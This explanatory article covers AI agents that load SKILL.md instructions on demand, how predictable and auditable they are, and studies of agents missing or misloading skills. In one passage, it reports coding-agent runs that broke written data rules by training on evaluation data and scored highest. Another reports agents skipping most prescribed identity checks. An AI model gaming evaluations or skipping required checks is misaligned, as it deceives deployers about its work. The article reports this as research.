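# Predictability and auditability of AI agents that load instructions on demand

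## How agents load instructions on demand

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in repeated steps. The model specifies a step, such as searching a folder or running a program. Ordinary software carries out the step and returns the result, which the model uses to specify the next one. *How Claude Code works*, published by the AI company Anthropic, describes this loop in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, as three phases that blend together: gathering information, acting, and checking what was done.

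The harness is the software around the model that assembles the text the model receives, runs the tools and records what happens. That text, called the context, consists of standing instructions, the conversation so far, the contents of any files the agent has opened and the output of its tools. The model's next step depends only on the context and what the model learned in training, so an instruction in a file on disk has no effect on the model until something copies it into the context.

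Every context has a maximum length, called the context window, and text in it costs money. Text is usually measured in tokens, which are fragments somewhat shorter than an average English word. An organisation with sixty written procedures could paste them all into one fixed prompt, but all sixty would then take up space and add to the cost of every task. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) also warns that instructions irrelevant to the task make the model follow the relevant ones less closely. The organisation can instead keep the procedures outside the context, show the model a list of them, and let it load one when a task seems to need it. In the format that many agent products now share, each such procedure is called a skill.

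### The SKILL.md file

A skill is a folder that contains a file named SKILL.md. The file below is an invented example on the pattern of the expense-report skill in Microsoft's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for Microsoft's agent-building software:

```
---
name: expense-report
description: Checks and files staff expense claims. Use for
  questions about what the company pays back.
---

1. Ask what the employee spent, on what date and why.
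2. If the answer is not obvious, read references/POLICY_FAQ.md.
3. Before filing a claim, run scripts/validate.py on it.
   Never file a claim that fails the check.
```

The lines between the dashes are the metadata, and the rest is the body. The open format requires only the two metadata fields shown here. It doesn't restrict the body, which is usually plain prose like a manager might write for a new employee. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates alongside SKILL.md. This example has one script and one reference document.

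Some products add their own fields to the open format. Claude Code adds more than a dozen, including one that removes certain tools from the agent while the skill is active and one that switches to a different model. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude Code ignores unrecognised fields and reports no error, so someone who misspells the name of a safeguard field may not notice that the safeguard is not working.

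### Progressive disclosure, step by step

Progressive disclosure means showing the model only a skill's metadata at first, then its body, then its supporting files. The website for Agent Skills, the open format, calls these stages discovery, activation and execution.

At startup, the harness searches a set of folders for skills and puts each one's name and description into the context. The folders belong to different people. *The Agent Skills Open Standard* (Vaughan, 2026) lists four sources for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: the project's repository, the user's home folder, an administrator's folder and the skills that ship with the product. Claude Code uses a similar range of sources and has its own rules for choosing between skills with the same name. It can also list more skills during a session, because it includes those in a project's subfolder only when the model first reads or edits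 a file there.

According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, this stage uses about 100 tokens per skill. Sixty skills therefore take up about 6,000 tokens, while their full instructions could take up nearly 300,000.

Suppose an employee asks whether the company will reimburse a 25% tip on a taxi ride, the question Microsoft uses to demonstrate its skill. The context contains the question and the skill descriptions, including one line about expense claims. If the model matches the question to that line, it requests the body of the skill. In Microsoft's software, it calls a tool named load_skill. On Anthropic's platform, it runs a shell command that prints the file. The body, which both companies advise keeping below 5,000 tokens, then enters the context. This step is called activation. Users can also activate a skill directly, without any matching, by typing its name after a slash in Claude Code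 or after a dollar sign in Codex.

The text that enters the context at this point can differ from the text on disk. A SKILL.md file for Claude Code may contain a shell command that the harness runs and replaces with its output before the model receives anything. In Anthropic's tutorial skill for summarising code changes, the harness inserts the current changes this way. The model can therefore receive different text each time the skill is activated, even if the file hasn't changed.

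During execution the model follows the instructions and opens supporting files as it needs them. These files take up no context until then, so a skill can include a whole manual. For the taxi question the model would read the policy FAQ but have no reason to run the validation script, since nobody is filing a claim. Unlike the text of a document, a script's code never enters the context; only its output does. This matters for tracing a decision because, if validate.py contains a spending limit, that limit affects the outcome even though the model sees only a result such as "Validation passed".

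Once loaded, the body stays in the conversation as a message, and Claude Code does not read the file again on later turns. In a long session, compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary, may shorten or drop the body.

### How much of a description the model receives

Unless the user names the skill, the second stage depends on the description, and length limits for descriptions vary by product. The open format allows 1,024 characters. Anthropic accepts only 200 for skills that users upload to its chat service, claude.ai. Claude Code allows a combined 1,536 characters for the description and an optional field for trigger phrases, and cuts off the rest, though users can change this limit.

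Claude Code also limits the length of the whole list, by default to 1% of the context window. For a window of a million tokens, the limit is around 10,000 tokens, enough for roughly a hundred skills with descriptions of ordinary length. When the list exceeds the limit, the harness keeps every name but removes descriptions, starting with the skills that the user invokes least. Two colleagues with identical skill libraries can therefore start the same task with different lists if they have used different skills in the past.

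An earlier version handled the overflow more harshly. According to the December 2025 blog post *claude code skills not triggering*, the harness allowed 15,000 characters for all descriptions together and left out the skills that did not fit, without warning the user. Its standing instructions also barred the model from using any skill that was not on the list. In *Skill descriptions are truncated in initial agent context*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported a similar problem. Cursor's cloud agents received only the first 80 characters of each description, and its local agents received none. This is a single bug report, but it illustrates why nobody can tell from a SKILL.md file alone what information the model will have when it chooses a skill.

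### Other routes into the context

Skills are one of several ways instructions reach a model. These ways differ mainly in who decides to include the text. The table describes Claude Code, except for the last row.

| Kind of text | What enters the context, and when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | All of it, at every step | Harness |
| Project file (CLAUDE.md) | All of it, at the start of the session; files in subfolders when the model opens something there | Harness |
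| Skill: metadata | Name and description, at the start | Harness |
| Skill: body | All of it, on activation | Model or user |
| Skill: supporting files | Each file when the model opens it | Model |
| Tool reached through MCP | Its name at the start, details and results on demand | Harness for the name, model for the rest |
| Plugin | Nothing of its own; each component follows its own rule | User or administrator, by installing it |
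| Procedure found by search | The top results of a query | Search system, then model |

The system prompt is the block of standing instructions that the harness places ahead of the conversation. It is present at every step, so a deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work) who has a copy knows what the model received. Project files work in nearly the same way. CLAUDE.md is a text file in which a team records facts and rules for one project, and Anthropic advises keeping it under 200 lines and moving longer procedures into skills. This shortens the text that is always loaded, but it also means the model usually has to choose to load the instructions that were moved.

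The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside services such as a database or a messaging system. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* distinguishes MCP connections from skills by what they provide. An MCP connection lets the agent query the database, while a skill explains which tables hold what and how the team likes its queries written. The distinction is less clear in the model's context, because a tool's description is also text that can influence the model.

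A plugin is a package that can bundle skills, MCP connections and hooks. Someone who installs a plugin for its database connection also adds its skills to the list the model chooses from. Hooks are pieces of code that the harness runs automatically at set points, such as before each tool call. They differ from the other mechanisms described here because the model does not choose whether they run, and they add nothing to the context unless they return output.

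Search becomes necessary once a library is too large to list. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) describes systems that rank skills in a large collection and pass the best matches to the model. The model chooses only from these matches, so it cannot choose a skill that the search ranked too low.

In Claude Code, a skill's author can change who is able to activate it. One metadata field stops the model from activating the skill on its own and removes the skill's description from the context. Anthropic recommends this for actions with side effects, such as deploying software. Another field hides the skill from the user's menu, so that only the model can activate it. The configuration of a subagent, a helper agent that works in a separate context, can also name skills whose full text the harness inserts at launch. The user, the model or the harness can therefore put the same SKILL.md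 file into the context, and a record that the skill was there does not show which of them did so.

### Origin and spread

The idea of a library outside the model is older than the SKILL.md format. Li traces it to two 2023 systems, Voyager and LATM, which stored procedures as program code for reuse. Researchers have since used the word "skill" for at least six kinds of object, including SKILL.md folders, lessons written in ordinary language, small trained additions to a model's weights, and records of past attempts.

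Anthropic introduced that folder in October 2025 in *Introducing Claude Skills*, which announced it for the company's chat apps, its programming interface and Claude Code. A technical article, Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), explained the design on 16 October. Barry Zhang, one of the article's three writers, wrote that skills came out of a prototype and followed naturally once the team realised that "bash + filesystem were all we needed" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Bash is a standard command line. Any agent that can open files can use a skill, which is probably much of the reason other companies adopted the format so quickly.

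On 18 December 2025 Anthropic made the specification an open standard (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic makes agent Skills an open standard*, 2025). That week Willison (2025) found seven adopters already listed on the format's website, including Cursor, GitHub and VS Code. OpenAI was not among them, but by 20 December it had added skills to its Codex documentation. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* now describes the same choice between activation by the user and by the model. In May 2026 Vaughan put the number of compatible tools at more than 30.

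Public collections of these instructions also grew. Anthropic first published a small repository of examples, and Li describes registries that support libraries of hundreds or thousands of reusable items. Most of the research came later. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, which runs to the end of May 2026, 2 date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. Li selected these papers and did not attempt a full count, but the increase is steep enough that the trend holds regardless. Most of the evidence about how these agents behave is therefore very recent.

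### Two questions for a deployer

According to the format's website, skills turn multi-step tasks into "consistent, auditable procedures", and Microsoft uses nearly the same words. That description fits the SKILL.md file, which is short and readable enough for anyone to check its instructions. But a deployer is responsible for what the agent did, which also depends on the skills the harness lists, the skill the model chooses and the supporting files it opens.

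In the taxi tip example, suppose the agent told the employee that the company would pay, but the finance department disagrees. The model may have answered from general knowledge without loading the skill. It may also have loaded the skill but skipped the FAQ, read an outdated FAQ, or followed a different skill about travel. Each of these errors needs a different fix, but the employee would have received much the same answer in every case.

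A deployer therefore needs to know whether such an agent's behaviour can be predicted from the library, the harness and the task. They also need to know whether someone can reconstruct, after the agent has acted, which instructions it had in its context and which of them governed the action.

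## What it means for such an agent to be predictable

An agent is predictable to the extent that a deployer can state in advance which actions it will take on a task. For the expense agent in the taxi example, the deployer might predict that it will run validate.py before filing any claim, and then count how often it does. The prediction can also be a probability, such as "on 95% of claims". To be useful, the probability has to be accurate and close to 0% or 100%. A deployer who knows that the agent validates 60% of claims can forecast fairly well how many it will validate next month, but can say little about whether it will validate the next one.

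*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines AI predictability as how far people can anticipate "key validity indicators", which are measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. It argues that anticipating a system's full behaviour is often unnecessary or impractical. For example, the deployer of the expense agent probably doesn't care how it words a search of the policy FAQ, but does care whether it files a claim that failed validation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "predictability" to mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches its chance of success. That helps a user decide when to check the agent's work, but it doesn't let a deployer predict what the agent will do.

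### Reliability, consistency and determinism

Reliability here means that the task succeeds. An agent can succeed without doing what its deployer expects. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave agents written business procedures. On the procedure for checking the identity of business customers, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that called fewer than half of the prescribed checking tools. An agent can also fail predictably. In one experiment in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a small model never solved 31 of 50 airline customer-service tasks, but its repeated attempts at those tasks were about as similar to each other as its attempts at tasks it sometimes solved.

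An agent is consistent if repeated runs on the same task match, but whether they match depends on what one compares. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write database queries for 42 questions, three times each. All three queries were correct for 86% of the questions, but their text was identical for only 62% (26 of 42).

Highly consistent behaviour isn't always foreseeable. Weber and Taneja, who work at the company Pheo, also built a component that fills in ready-made query templates. It gave the same results every time they repeated its 456 inputs. But in all 51 cases where a template needed the first day of the next month as an end date, the component supplied the last day of the current month. Nobody could have foreseen this error from the component's consistency alone, but it was predictable once such dates had been tested.

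Determinism is stricter still, requiring that the same input always produce exactly the same output. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A temperature of zero removes the deliberate randomness, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) lists sources of variation that remain, such as changing databases, failing tools and updates by the model's provider. Even an unchanged model's output can vary. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison, attributes this mainly to the changing load on the provider's servers, which alters how many requests a server processes together.

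A deterministic system can still surprise its deployer. Weber and Taneja built a version of their component that recognised questions by fixed phrases. It always treated the same wording the same way, but it recognised none of 40 rewordings of questions it could answer. The deployer of such a system would have to predict how the next employee will phrase a request in order to predict what the system will do.

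### Splitting the prediction in two

For an agent with skills, a forecast has to cover which skills the agent loads and what it does with them in its context. Let *a* be an action, *t* a task, *L* the skill library and *S* a set of skills that the agent might load. With the model and harness fixed,

$$P(a \mid t, L) = \sum_{S \subseteq L} P(S \mid t, L)\, P(a \mid t, L, S)$$

The formula multiplies the probability that the agent loads exactly a given set of skills by the probability that it then takes the action, and adds up the results for every possible set, including the empty set. *L* appears in the last term because the descriptions of unloaded skills are still in the context and may affect the model.

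A library of sixty skills has more than a billion billion possible sets. For a rule that appears in only one skill, though, the deployer can usually put them into two groups, according to whether they include that skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expense agent validates claims 95% of the time if it has loaded the skill and 30% of the time if it hasn't. If it loads the skill on 90% of claims, the overall rate is

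$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.885$$

or 88.5%. If it loads the skill on only 40% of claims, the rate falls to 56%, although the skill's text and the agent's obedience to it are unchanged.

Loading matters this much because the agent behaves so differently without the skill. If it validated 90% of claims even without the skill, the same drop in loading would lower the overall rate only from 94.5% to 92%. Loading failures therefore matter most for rules that a model wouldn't follow by default, such as a company's own spending limits.

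An agent is more likely to miss a skill when a task needs several. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an agent with a 60% chance of loading each of four skills will load all four about 13% of the time, if the choices are independent and the agent doesn't recover from a miss. With a 90% chance for each skill, it would load all four about 66% of the time.

### How much agents vary without skills

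Agents vary between runs even when they have no skills to choose from. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The agents could search, open a passage or submit an answer. Over ten runs per question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2. In a smaller test at temperature zero, two of the models used a single sequence per question, but Llama still averaged 2.3 over five runs.

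In Mehta's data, the models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time where they used four or more. Part of this gap exists because hard questions cause both errors and variation. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent was consistent but its majority answer was marked wrong.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) looked separately at which tools agents call and what inputs they give them. It tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, and ran each model ten times per task, for 1,140 runs in total. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so the differences between runs came from the models.

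Yagubyan compared two runs by counting the tool names that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. If one run looks up a contact and sends an email, and another also checks the calendar in between, they differ by one step out of three, so their similarity is 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87. He also measured the share of arguments, the values the agent enters into a tool, that two runs had in common at each step. This averaged 0.69, and 0.52 on deliberately vague requests. The argument measure drops to zero when two runs call different tools at the same step, so it somewhat exaggerates the gap between the tool and argument averages.

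Tool order may be less stable on longer tasks. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on customer-service requests and on research tasks that involved web browsing and file handling. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied more in the order. This fits Yagubyan's result that the kinds of action vary least, followed by their order and then the arguments. The final wording varies most, and fewer than 5% of the replies in Yagubyan's runs matched exactly. A deployer's forecast is therefore more likely to hold up if it covers which tools the agent will call and includes arguments only where they matter.

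The quality of a coding agent's work also varies between identical runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times under fixed settings. Results typically varied more between identical runs than average results did between combinations.

Ten of the 312 runs also broke the task's written rules about data, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and seven of those ten had the highest scores. At that rate, a deployer who made three trial runs would see no violation about 91% of the time. A few trials can show what an agent usually does, but they give little information about rare violations, which are often what a deployer most needs to predict.

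### Whether skills add or remove variation

The Agent Skills website promises consistent procedures. The idea is reasonable, since an agent without a procedure has to work one out each time, and a written one should remove much of that improvisation. In a spreadsheet example from *Agent Skills Matter* (2026), agents with and without a skill completed the same edits, but only those with the skill checked for merged cells first. In one case, the agent with the skill also reopened the file afterwards to confirm that the other cells were unchanged. A deployer who had read the skill could have predicted those checks.

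How far a written procedure determines an agent's actions depends on the model and on how specific the text is. Schabert and Peters ran 15,475 trials with four models on procedures from 13 areas of business. They put the whole procedure in the prompt, so the agent didn't have to choose to load it. The models still used between 7 and 20 different tool sequences per area on average. Some of this variety was legitimate, because the trials covered different tasks and some procedures branch. But on an unbranched procedure for classifying dangerous goods, the smallest model used 18 sequences and the strongest used one.

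When the software instead released the procedure one step at a time, the share of trials in which the agent called at least half the expected tools rose from 76–95% to 95–99%, depending on the model. Step-by-step delivery cost two to three times as much, and the three larger models gave slightly fewer correct answers. When the test required every expected tool, two of the models did worse with this method.

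*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) attributes its agent's steadier scores to skills that spell out an executable procedure, whereas more general skills leave choices to the agent on each run. The comparison is weak evidence, since the agents worked on partly different sets of tasks, but the explanation is plausible because an instruction like "Check the claim carefully" leaves the agent much more to decide than "run scripts/validate.py".

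The opposing argument is that the agent makes a choice before it has read any procedure. Lee and colleagues point out that editing a skill's body can't change that choice. The deployer also has to forecast which instructions will be in the context, which isn't necessary with a fixed prompt.

A skill can improve an agent's behaviour while making it harder to predict, as the invented numbers from the expense example show. Without the skill, the agent validates 30% of claims, so a deployer who always predicts that it won't validate is right 70% of the time. With a skill that loads on 40% of claims, the agent validates 56% of them, and the best possible prediction is right only 56% of the time. The skill would have to load on more than about 62% of claims before the deployer could predict the agent better than without it.

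The case for skills therefore holds only if the agent loads the skill nearly every time it applies, follows it once loaded, and finds in it a procedure specific enough to determine the actions the deployer cares about. The case against them holds only if loading varies in ways the deployer can't foresee, the agent acts differently when the skill isn't loaded, and an alternative works better. For example, if pasting sixty procedures into one prompt lowered compliance with the validation rule from 95% to 80%, a skill that loaded on more than 77% of claims would still produce higher compliance.

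The studies of repeated runs don't settle how predictable these agents are. Lee and colleagues note that consistency in calling tools doesn't show how consistently agents load skills, or whether an agent that loads the wrong skill corrects itself after reading it. Their experiment, with a planned 20,400 trials, has no results yet. Other researchers have measured separately how often agents load skills and how often they follow them. Which argument applies to a given agent depends on those rates.

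### Testing a changed skill against its own record

A deployer who edits a skill wants to know whether the agent will still act as it did before. Even the old version produces different runs, so a test that demanded an exact match would reject almost every edit. Weber and Taneja propose to use that variation as the yardstick. The new version should stray no further from the old version's record than the old version itself does when it runs again. They designed this test, which they call trace conformance, for replacing a skill that the model reasons through with a faster script, but the same logic could apply to other edits. It works as follows:

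1. The software reduces each run to a sequence of events, such as tool calls, document searches, refusals and requests for human help. It keeps the type of each argument but discards the values and all free text.
2. It selects past runs of the old version for comparison, including every run with an irreversible action, a refusal or a correction by a person.
3. It requires the new version to match the record exactly on consequential actions.
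4. For the remaining steps, it runs the old version several more times and measures how far each run departs from the record. It then does the same for the new version and uses a statistical test to check whether the new version's departures tend to be larger.

Suppose new runs of the old expense skill differ from its record by one or two steps. An edited version that also differs by one or two steps passes. If the edited version differs by six steps, the decision goes to a later stage that ends in human review, because the change might be an improvement. If the old version varies so much that almost any edit would pass, Weber and Taneja would declare the test unusable for that skill.

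They haven't run the complete test, but they checked its rules against errors from their own experiments. Their template component answered 50 of 80 deliberately tricky questions and got 13 wrong. The test would have missed 11 of the 13, however strict its threshold, mainly because the component had chosen the right template and entered a wrong value. Likewise, an expense agent that filed a claim for $500 instead of $50 would leave the same sequence of events as one that filed the correct amount. Yagubyan found that variation in arguments didn't predict failure, but many of the differences in his tasks were harmless, such as "Alice" versus "alice". A deployer using this test would need separate checks on amounts, dates and recipients.

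The test also uses the old version as its standard, so an edited skill that repeats an old mistake passes. It does not test whether the agent decides to use a skill. In the formula above, it covers the probability of an action given the loaded skills but not the probability of loading them.

Weber and Taneja added templates to their component and gave it questions that none of the templates could answer. It wrongly accepted 18.8% of these questions when the collection held at least twenty templates and one of them resembled the question, but none when only one of those conditions held. Their design doesn't retest existing skills when someone adds a new one, so a skill that passed can later start to misfire without any change to its own files.

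## Whether the agent loads the right skill

Misrouting takes four forms, which the expense agent can illustrate:

- No load: the agent answers the taxi-tip question without opening the expense skill.
- Wrong load: the agent answers it from a travel-booking skill instead.
- Late load: the agent files a claim, opens the expense skill afterwards and only then reads that it should have run validate.py first.
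- Unneeded load: an employee wants a summary of a newspaper article about expense fraud, and the agent opens the expense skill and asks when the employee spent the money.

When a task needs several skills, the agent can also load one and miss the rest. Of the four errors, only a missed load leaves no loading event in the record, and it is also the most common error in the largest experiment on the subject.

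### What happens as the library grows

In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) used 82 tasks from SkillsBench, a public benchmark. The tasks include simulating a car's cruise control and finding fraudulent invoices. Each comes with working files, a program that checks the result, and the skills that its designers consider relevant. The relevant skills were available in every run, and only the number of irrelevant skills beside them changed (0, 10, 100 or 1,000). The researchers sampled the irrelevant skills at random from more than 20,000 that they had downloaded from a skill marketplace.

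Three open-weight models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) each attempted every task three times at each library size. The prompt told them to check for a matching skill before running any commands. Liu and colleagues measured recall, the share of the needed skills that the agent opened.

| Irrelevant skills added | Recall of needed skills | Runs that loaded nothing | Tasks solved in at least one of three runs |
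|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

With 1,000 irrelevant skills available, more than half of the runs used no skill. Only about 7% of runs opened a skill that wasn't needed, and 76% to 89% of the skills the agents opened were needed, depending on the model. Some of these unneeded skills were near-duplicates of the right ones, such as a skill named pdf-reader opened in place of one named pdf.

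Recall fell as irrelevant skills were added to the library, even on tasks that needed a single skill, where it dropped from 91.9% to 38.0%. On tasks that needed four or more skills, recall was 58.8% before any irrelevant skills were added and fell to 14.8%.

Task success fell much less than recall because the models could often complete the task without the skill. With 100 irrelevant skills, GLM-5's recall dropped from 79.6% to 55.0%, while its success rate fell only from 57.3% to 56.1%, so a deployer who watched only the success rate would have missed the drop in recall. The benchmark also counts a task as solved if any of three attempts passes, which hides some unreliability. It checks only the finished work, which can be correct even when the agent has skipped steps, as in Schabert and Peters's trials.

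Liu and colleagues repeated the test with three proprietary models on 37 of the tasks. When the number of irrelevant skills rose from 0 to 1,000, recall fell from 81.3% to 30.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 77.4% to 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 76.2% to 49.3% for GPT-5.4. Claude still solved 62.2% of the tasks, down from 64.9%. The subset is too small to rank the models, but the results suggest that the problem can be harder to notice in a more capable model, because it depends less on the skill to complete the task.

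### Why agents miss skills that are on the list

The skill descriptions were usually clear enough for the models to recognise the right skill, but the models often failed to load it while working. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking the same models only to choose skills for the same tasks from the same lists. With 1,000 irrelevant skills on the list, the models picked 73.9% of the needed skills, compared with the 27.4% they had loaded while working. For GLM-5, the figures were 82.5% and 20.9%.

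Context length appears to explain only a small part of the missed skills, although a thousand descriptions make the context much longer and models often use long contexts poorly. Liu and colleagues took ten tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills and replaced the name, description and file location of every irrelevant skill with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. They left the needed skills readable. Recall rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, compared with 73.5% on the same tasks with no irrelevant skills. The share of runs that loaded nothing fell from 62.2% to 23.6%.

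The researchers then masked one field at a time. Hiding only the descriptions raised recall to 63.3%, almost as much as hiding everything, while hiding only the names raised it to 43.7% and only the locations to 47.5%. The descriptions therefore seem to cause most of the drop in recall. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model working on a task treats each description as a small conditional instruction ("load this if the task involves spreadsheets"), so a thousand of them compete with one another and with the task. This is an interpretation of the agents' behaviour, since nobody examined the models' internals.

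The masking result is strong evidence against length as the main cause. It is weaker evidence about what kind of competition matters, because masking everything else also leaves the needed skills as the only readable entries, which makes them conspicuous. The single-field tests ran only once per task and model, so small differences between them mean little.

Prompting the agents to consider skills before starting raised recall on the ten tasks from 18.6% to 44.6%. But the plans in their first responses included only 39.9% of the needed skills, whereas the same models identified 70.6% when they only had to select skills. So part of the difficulty comes from choosing skills and starting work in the same step. In one run, GLM-5 planned to load three skills for the cruise-control task but opened only one, and it failed the task.

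### Missed skills and wrong choices

Missed loads are also the main failure in much smaller libraries. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 177 tasks built around 79 real skills. In one experiment, agents ran in Claude Code with libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, made up of the right skill and random others. Agents loaded the right skill less often in larger libraries, but most of the decline came between 1 and 10 skills, especially for weaker models. In nearly all the failures, the agent opened no skill. Wrong choices stayed below a few percent and mostly involved skills with broad descriptions, such as test-driven-development.

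The harness can also affect how often a model loads the right skill. In the main Skill-Use test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the right skill on 32.4% of tasks in Claude Code and 65.0% in Codex, while GPT-5.5 did so on about 97% in both. A deployer therefore can't assume that a loading rate measured in one product will hold in another, even with the same model.

An earlier experiment found wrong choices instead. Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gave two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, libraries of 5 to 200 invented skills and asked them to name the right one for each request. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to about 20 skills and fell to roughly 20% at 200. The results fit the curve

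$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \frac{\alpha}{1 + (N/\kappa)^{\gamma}}$$

where *N* is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. The estimate of κ was about 92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o.

Li describes this as a phase transition at a capacity threshold, κ. This threshold is a poor guide to a safe library size because the model already chooses the wrong skill about half the time when a library reaches it. The curve for GPT-4o-mini gives about 90% accuracy at 20 skills, 72% at 50 and 45% at 100. Li therefore recommends staying below the size at which accuracy falls fastest, which is smaller than κ.

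Li also found that similarity between skills affects accuracy more than the number of skills does. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When Li kept the total at 20 but paired each skill with a similar one, such as one for sums and one for averages, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points.

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, tested resemblance with real skills and newer models. They made selection a separate task, in which a model could list, search and read skills before naming its choice. They scored each choice with F1, a measure that falls when the model misses a needed skill or adds an unneeded one:

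$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{needed skills chosen}}{\text{skills chosen} + \text{skills needed}}$$

A model that picks the one needed skill and one extra scores 0.67. With 50 unrelated skills added, GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.87. With 50 close look-alikes instead, their scores fell to 0.59 and 0.71.

The same researchers then added real skills to the library until selection failed. F1 fell by 0.1 after about 45 added skills for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 55 for GPT-5.5 and about 195 for Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed every needed skill in 80% of cases at about 6,400 added skills, and Gemini did so at about 35,000. At 50,000, Claude still found at least one needed skill in 60% of cases.

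These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they gave the models different ways to fail:

| Test | Added skills | Is selection a separate task? | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, up to 1,000 added | Random, mostly unrelated | No | No load |
| Han and colleagues, up to 29 added | Random | No | No load |
| Li, up to 200 in total | Invented, many overlapping | Yes, and the model must name a skill | Wrong skill |
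| Zhu and colleagues, 50 added | Unrelated or similar, compared | Yes, and the model may name none | Imprecise choice, worse with similar skills |

An agent in the middle of a task can always continue without a skill, so its easiest error is to load nothing. Li's prompt asked only for a skill's identifier, so every error was a wrong choice. An agent also has little reason to pick an unrelated skill, but it can mistake a similar one for the right one. A company library is likely to lead to both missed skills and wrong choices, because it mixes unrelated procedures with similar ones, such as the expense rules of two departments.

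Zhu and colleagues came closest to this mixture when they had agents carry out whole tasks with two unrelated and three similar skills added. Gemini 3.1 Pro's selection score fell from 98 to 78 out of 100, and that of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, fell from 92 to 44. GPT-5.5's score fell only from 100 to 96.

Making skill selection a separate step also seems to affect how often agents load skills they don't need. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that were on the same topic as a skill but didn't require its procedure. Six models agreed on most of the tasks but split on nine, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each opened the skill needlessly on seven of those. In general, the models that were best at using relevant skills were worse at leaving unneeded ones alone. In the SkillCoach selection test, by contrast, most models reliably declined to choose a skill when none applied, perhaps because "no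 skill" was an explicit option. Deployers who push an agent to load skills more readily should therefore also check for unneeded loads.

Late loading has received the least attention. Han and colleagues mention that Qwen3.6-Max opened skills later than other models, so some of its runs reached the step limit before it opened a skill and were counted as not loading one. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as loaded whenever the agent opened it, even after the relevant work was done, so their recall figures could overstate the share of skills loaded in time to be useful.

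### Selecting skills before the task begins

If models choose skills better when choosing is their only task, the obvious remedy is to have them choose before they start the work. Liu and colleagues compared three versions of this idea. In each, a selector gives the agent only the names and descriptions of at most five skills, and the agent still has to open them.

In the first version, a language model reads the task and all the skill descriptions, then names the skills to load. The second uses search. An embedding model turns the task and each description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the software takes the five skills whose descriptions are closest to the task. The third combines the two. A language model writes a short search query for each ability the task seems to require, the software pools the best matches for each query, and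 a language model chooses skills from that pool.

The table compares them with ordinary loading when the library holds 1,000 irrelevant skills. The last column shows how many needed skills the agent could see, out of an average of 2.52 per task.

| Who chooses | Recall of needed skills | Tasks solved | Tokens per run | Median delay before work starts | Needed skills visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
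| Agent, during the task | 27.4% | 38.6% | 1,966,000 | None | 2.52 |
| Model, beforehand | 62.0% | 51.6% | 547,000 | 19 seconds | 1.78 |
| Search, beforehand | 58.6% | 46.5% | 503,000 | Not measured | 1.85 |
| Search and model, beforehand | 67.1% | 52.8% | 554,000 | 41 seconds | 1.97 |

All three selectors more than doubled recall and cut token use by over 70%, because the agent no longer had a thousand descriptions in its context at every step. They also brought task success close to or slightly above its level with no irrelevant skills. However, each selector left out between a fifth and nearly a third of the needed skills, and the agent had no way to recover them. Some of these omissions were inevitable, since three of the 82 tasks need six or seven skills and the selectors could give the agent only five.

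The advantage of a selection step depends on the size of the library. With ten irrelevant skills, agents that chose for themselves solved 54.3% of tasks, slightly more than with any selector. With 100, selection by a model did best, solving 54.9% of tasks compared with 49.4% for ordinary loading. With 10,000, the full list was too long for a model to read. The combined method then solved 50.4% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for search alone, partly because a single search query can match only one part of a task and miss the others. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a selection step for libraries of about 100 skills or more.

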